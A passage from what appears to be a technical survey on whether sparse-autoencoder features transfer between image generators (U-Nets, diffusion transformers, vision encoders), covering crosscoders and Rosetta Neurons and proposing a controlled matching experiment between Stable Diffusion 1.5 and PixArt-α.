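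To measure how specific the features were, they used photographs of cats and dogs labelled by breed. For each of the 1,000 most active features, the score is the standard deviation of the breed numbers among the ten photographs that activate the feature most. A feature that responds to a single breed scores zero:

| Generator | Layer | Spread of breed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | bottleneck | 9.48 |
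| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | second enlarging stage | 8.59 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | best result | 9.67 |
| Diffusion transformer | block 6 | 10.18 |
| Diffusion transformer | block 14 | 9.05 |
| Diffusion transformer | block 22 | 9.84 |

In both architectures, the most breed-specific features were somewhere in the middle of the layers examined. The gap between the two U-Nets (1.08) was larger than the gap between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the best transformer block (0.46). The U-Nets differ mainly in their text encoder and training data, so those may matter at least as much as the architecture. Small classifiers trained on the activations showed a similar pattern, identifying the breed with 88.6% accuracy from both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the transformer, but with 84.7% from Stable Diffusion 2.1.

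The score is crude because breed numbers are arbitrary, so a feature that mixes breeds 1 and 2 gets a better score than one that mixes breeds 1 and 37. If the dataset's 37 breeds have consecutive numbers, ten photographs picked at random would score a little over 10. The average feature in every row of the table is therefore only slightly more breed-specific than chance, although the paper includes some clean examples, such as features for Keeshonds and Samoyeds. The best layer also depends on the dataset. On Caltech-101, which has broader categories such as elephants and sailing ships, the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 9.35 and the second enlarging stage scored 21.33.

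The architectures differed in one respect, which was that some features in the U-Net's bottleneck grouped photographs by the animal's position or pose, whatever its breed. The researchers found no such pattern in the transformer's early or late blocks. They suggest that transformers have less of a built-in tendency to organise information by location, but the two models also had different training data, which could explain the difference.

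In *ReaDiT Guidance*, Mahajan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict depth, pose or edges from a generator's activations, then used the predictions to guide the image. To decide which blocks to use, they coloured images by the first three principal components of the activations. The colourings differed clearly between three stages of SDXL's enlarging path but looked much the same across the last nine blocks of Stable Diffusion 3.

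Linear maps from one transformer block's activations to those of each other block explained 70% of the variance on average. The paper gives no such figure for SDXL, so its comparison between the architectures is only visual. Some similarity between the transformer's blocks is to be expected, because each block only adds an update to the same residual stream.

Because of this redundancy, a network that used one block of Stable Diffusion 3 predicted depth more accurately than one that used the last ten together. The redundancy could also help explain why Surkov and colleagues got good results on FLUX.1 by adding a feature from layer 18 to the output of every later layer. This works best if a direction means much the same thing in all of those layers.

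But similar activations don't guarantee similar dictionaries. The remaining 30% of the variance may contain many of the details that distinguish the blocks, and a few dimensions with very large values can account for much of the other 70%. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, the share of usable features varied widely between SAEs on different blocks of the same transformer. A U-Net feature will therefore probably have rough matches in several transformer blocks rather than a good match in one.

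### One dictionary for several vision models

The most direct evidence for concept transfer comes from models that analyse images instead of generating them. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on three image encoders at once: DINOv2, which had learned from unlabelled images; SigLIP, which had learned from images with captions; and a vision transformer (ViT), which had learned from labelled images.

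Each model $i$ has its own encoder and decoder, but all of them share one list of 6,144 feature strengths. At each training step, the method picks one model at random, encodes its activation $a_i$, and uses the result to reconstruct the activations of all the models for the same image patch:

$$s = \text{TopK}\bigl(W_i(a_i - b_i)\bigr), \qquad \hat a_j = D_j\,s \quad \text{for every model } j$$

The loss adds up the reconstruction errors for all $j$. Feature 12 therefore has a different direction in each model, which solves the problem of coordinates and lengths, but training pushes it to stand for the same thing in all of them. The whole process took about three days on one graphics card.

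The shared features reconstructed each model's activations from another model's more accurately than guessing the average would, but less accurately than from the model's own. They included colours, curves, dog faces and groups of animals. More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three models, but not necessarily on the same patches, so the researchers also counted how often all three models activated a feature on the same patch. For roughly the 100 most important features, this happened in 50% to 80% of the cases where a given model activated the feature. On average, the share was 34% for SigLIP, 33% for the ViT and 27% for DINOv2.

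Some features appeared in only one model. DINOv2 had features for converging perspective lines and tilted views, which the researchers attribute to its training on different crops of the same image. If training influences image encoders this much, two generators trained on different data could also differ for reasons unrelated to whether they are U-Nets or transformers.

Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important features are also the most universal. Among features that were active together at least 1,000 times, importance had a correlation of 0.89 with the number of joint activations. Part of this correlation comes from how the two are measured, because importance depends on a feature's average strength, and a feature that is active more often tends to score higher on both.

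The shared dictionary also differs from those of SAEs trained separately on each model. Between 23% and 38% of its directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a matched direction in the separate SAE for the same model. The rest could be shared concepts that ordinary SAEs miss, or products of the joint training. These figures are hard to judge, because even two SAEs trained on the same language model with different seeds often share less than half of their features.

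### Crosscoders and the bias towards sharing

Crosscoders, which Lindsey et al. introduced in 2024, are closely related to universal SAEs. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses them to compare language models with activations of different lengths. A crosscoder reads both models' activations for the same input, averages the feature scores, and reconstructs both activations from one sparse list. A feature counts as shared if its direction is about equally long in both decoders, and as specific to one model if its direction in the other model's decoder is close to zero.

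The paper notes that this design favours shared features, because a feature that reduces the error in both models lowers the loss more than a feature that reduces it in only one. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found that the standard method overestimates how much two language models have in common when their activations are very different.

That is the situation with a U-Net and a transformer. Universal SAEs have a similar bias, since every feature has to help reconstruct the activations of all the models. If someone trained a joint dictionary on SDXL and FLUX.1 and found thousands of shared features, the number alone would be weak evidence that features carry over between the two models.

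### Matching features after training

One way to avoid this bias is to analyse each model separately and look for matches afterwards. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) did this with individual neurons and channels. It generated 1,600 images with a GAN, ran them through five recognition models, and recorded where every unit was active in each image. After enlarging these activation maps to the same size, it correlated each GAN unit with each unit in the recognition models, over all images and positions. It kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches.

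About 50 concepts typically passed this filter for a given set of models and images, including heads, hands, contours, shading and the colour red. The researchers could also use the matches to edit images. For example, they could generate a cat in the pose of a photographed dog by searching for a GAN input that produced the same pattern of activity as the photograph.

The method compares when and where units are active, so the models don't need to have the same coordinates or share a training objective that could itself create matches. But fifty concepts is a small number compared with the thousands of units in these networks, and each match was between a generator and a recognition model rather than between two generators. It is difficult to make two GANs process the same image, because a GAN can't take an existing picture as input. This is much easier with diffusion models, because researchers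 can add noise to a photograph and give it to both models.

Shared units may also be easier to interpret. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), neurons with counterparts in other models looked more coherent than others in the same layers, both in a language model and in the image encoder OpenCLIP. The visual comparison covered only a small sample, but it agrees with the paper's measurements. If the same holds for SAE features, matching dictionaries across generators would help researchers decide which features to trust.

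### Video and autoregressive generators

Most current video generators are diffusion transformers, so many of the same methods might work on them. Mahajan and colleagues trained their prediction networks on CogVideoX, a video model, using single frames and the activations of one block. The networks could guide depth, pose and edges in the generated videos, but they controlled fast motion poorly. This result shows that a supervised method can transfer to a video model, and that the model's activations contain the same kinds of spatial information as an image model's. It doesn't show whether a dictionary trained on a video model would contain the same features, or how it would represent motion, which has no counterpart in an image generator.

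Autoregressive generators differ even more from image diffusion models. They produce an image piece by piece, as a language model produces text, so there are no denoising steps to compare, and a position has no information about later pieces. We know of no test that applies a dictionary from an image diffusion model to either kind of generator, or matches features between them.

### An experiment with two unrelated generators

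Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PixArt-α would be a good pair for a first direct test of whether features carry over. They were trained separately and use different text encoders, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a U-Net while PixArt-α is a transformer. They also work in the same latent space, so both can receive the same noisy image.

The researchers would add the same noise to each of 100,000 captioned photographs and run both generators once per photograph at several noise levels. They would then train SAEs on several layers of each model, using at least three seeds per layer and centring or whitening the activations where necessary. Running PixArt-α on all the photographs at one noise level would take about 20 minutes on a processor that performs 100 trillion operations a second, so most of the computing time would go to training the SAEs.

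To find matches, they would resize all the heat maps to the same grid and compute the correlation between feature $i$ in model A and feature $j$ in model B over all photographs and positions:

$$r_{ij} = \text{corr}\bigl(s^A_i,\, s^B_j\bigr)$$

Two features would count as a match if each is the other's most correlated feature on half of the photographs and their correlation on the other half is above a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. The first half would also determine which layers to compare, so that choosing the best of many pairs doesn't inflate the result.

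The share of matching features, $m$, means little without a scale. Even two SAEs trained on the same layer won't match perfectly, and some matches will arise by chance. A fairer score would be

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{m_{\text{between models}} - m_{\text{chance}}}{m_{\text{between seeds}} - m_{\text{chance}}}$$

For example, if 18% of features match between the generators, 40% match between seeds and 2% match by chance, the score is $16/38$, or 42%. The experiment would need several controls:

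| Control | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Different seeds on the same layer | Gives the highest match rate one can expect |
| Heat maps paired with those of a different photograph | Gives the chance rate, including features for fixed places such as the image border |
| Generators with randomised weights | Reveals matches that come from the photograph itself, such as colour |
| Empty prompts | Reveals matches that come from the caption |
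| Stable Diffusion 1.5 against 2.1 | Separates the effect of the architecture from that of separate training |
| SDXL against SDXL Turbo | Checks that the method detects transfer where it should exist |

Matching heat maps would establish concept transfer. To test dictionary transfer, the researchers would fit a linear map $M$ that predicts the transformer's activations from the U-Net's, and use it to translate each U-Net direction $f$ into $Mf$. They could then add $Mf$ to PixArt-α's activations while it generates new images, and score those images with an image-text model that wasn't used to choose the features.

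A transfer test should compare the translated feature with the best feature from PixArt-α's own dictionary, and with two other directions translated by the same map: a U-Net feature for a different concept and a random U-Net direction. If random directions steer just as well after translation, the U-Net's dictionary has contributed nothing. A translated dense direction would also be a useful comparison, because a good map might carry over any meaningful U-Net direction, whether or not it comes from an SAE.

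Features in two models might well match closely even though their directions, once translated from one model to the other, have no effect on the second model's images. This could happen if, for instance, the relation between the two sets of activations isn't linear. People could then reuse labels from the first generator to interpret the second, but would still have to train a new dictionary to edit the second generator's images.
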